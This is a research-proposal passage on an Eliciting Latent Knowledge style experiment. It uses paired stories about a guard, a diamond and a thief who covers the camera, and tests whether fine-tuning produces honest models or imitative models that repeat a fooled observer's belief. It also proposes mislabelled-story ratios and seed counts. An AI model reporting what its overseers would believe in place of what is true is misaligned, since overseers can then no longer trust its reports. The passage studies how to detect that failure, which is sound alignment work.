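The fine-tuning task could be a set of short stories about a guard who watches a diamond through a camera. Each story describes everything that happens, on and off camera, and the label is the guard's answer to "Is the diamond still there?" In the training stories, the diamond is sometimes gone, but the guard is always right, so both solutions fit every label.

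Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a way to tell honest models from imitative ones. The test stories would come in pairs that look identical on camera. In one, nothing happens, and in the other, a thief covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond before taking it. An imitative model says the diamond is there in both cases, whereas an honest one says so only in the first. Yes-or-no questions are best for this. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that an open question may have no single honest answer, because the model also has to choose which true things to mention.

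To create the starting points, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model the same amount of practice on stories about other subjects, such as card games or lost luggage:

| Starting point | Answers during practice |
| --- | --- |
| Truth | What really happened |
| Belief | What an observer in the story would say |
| Mixed | Either one, depending on which the prompt requests |
| Control | None, only unrelated text |

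The practice stories would have to include mistaken observers, since otherwise the truth and belief versions would teach the network the same thing. This approach requires practice tasks with known answers, as constructing starting weights generally does.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers should ask each copy explicitly what happened and what the guard would say, and also record how it answers the ordinary question. If a copy can't predict what the guard would say, its later honest answers show only that it couldn't imitate the guard. If the copy with truth practice is already honest and stays that way, fine-tuning has preserved a habit. The result would be stronger if the copies answered alike before fine-tuning and differently after it, as in the diagonal network.

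Every copy would then train on the same fine-tuning examples in the same order. It is essential to repeat the whole procedure with many seeds, because a run might end up fully honest or fully imitative by chance. If both outcomes are equally likely, the standard error of the share of honest models is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100. Testing the models at intervals during training would show whether they start out honest and drift toward imitation, as some students in the weak-to-strong experiments seem to have done.

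The researchers could repeat the experiment with a few stories in which the thief fools the guard and the label is wrong. Making these 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of the stories would show how many wrong labels each starting point can withstand.

A harder version would replace the guard with human labelers answering questions that people often get wrong. Language models learn a lot about human mistakes in pretraining, so imitation should be easier to learn than in the stories. Researchers would need to run this version on models of several sizes, because larger models may be better at both representing the truth and predicting the labelers.
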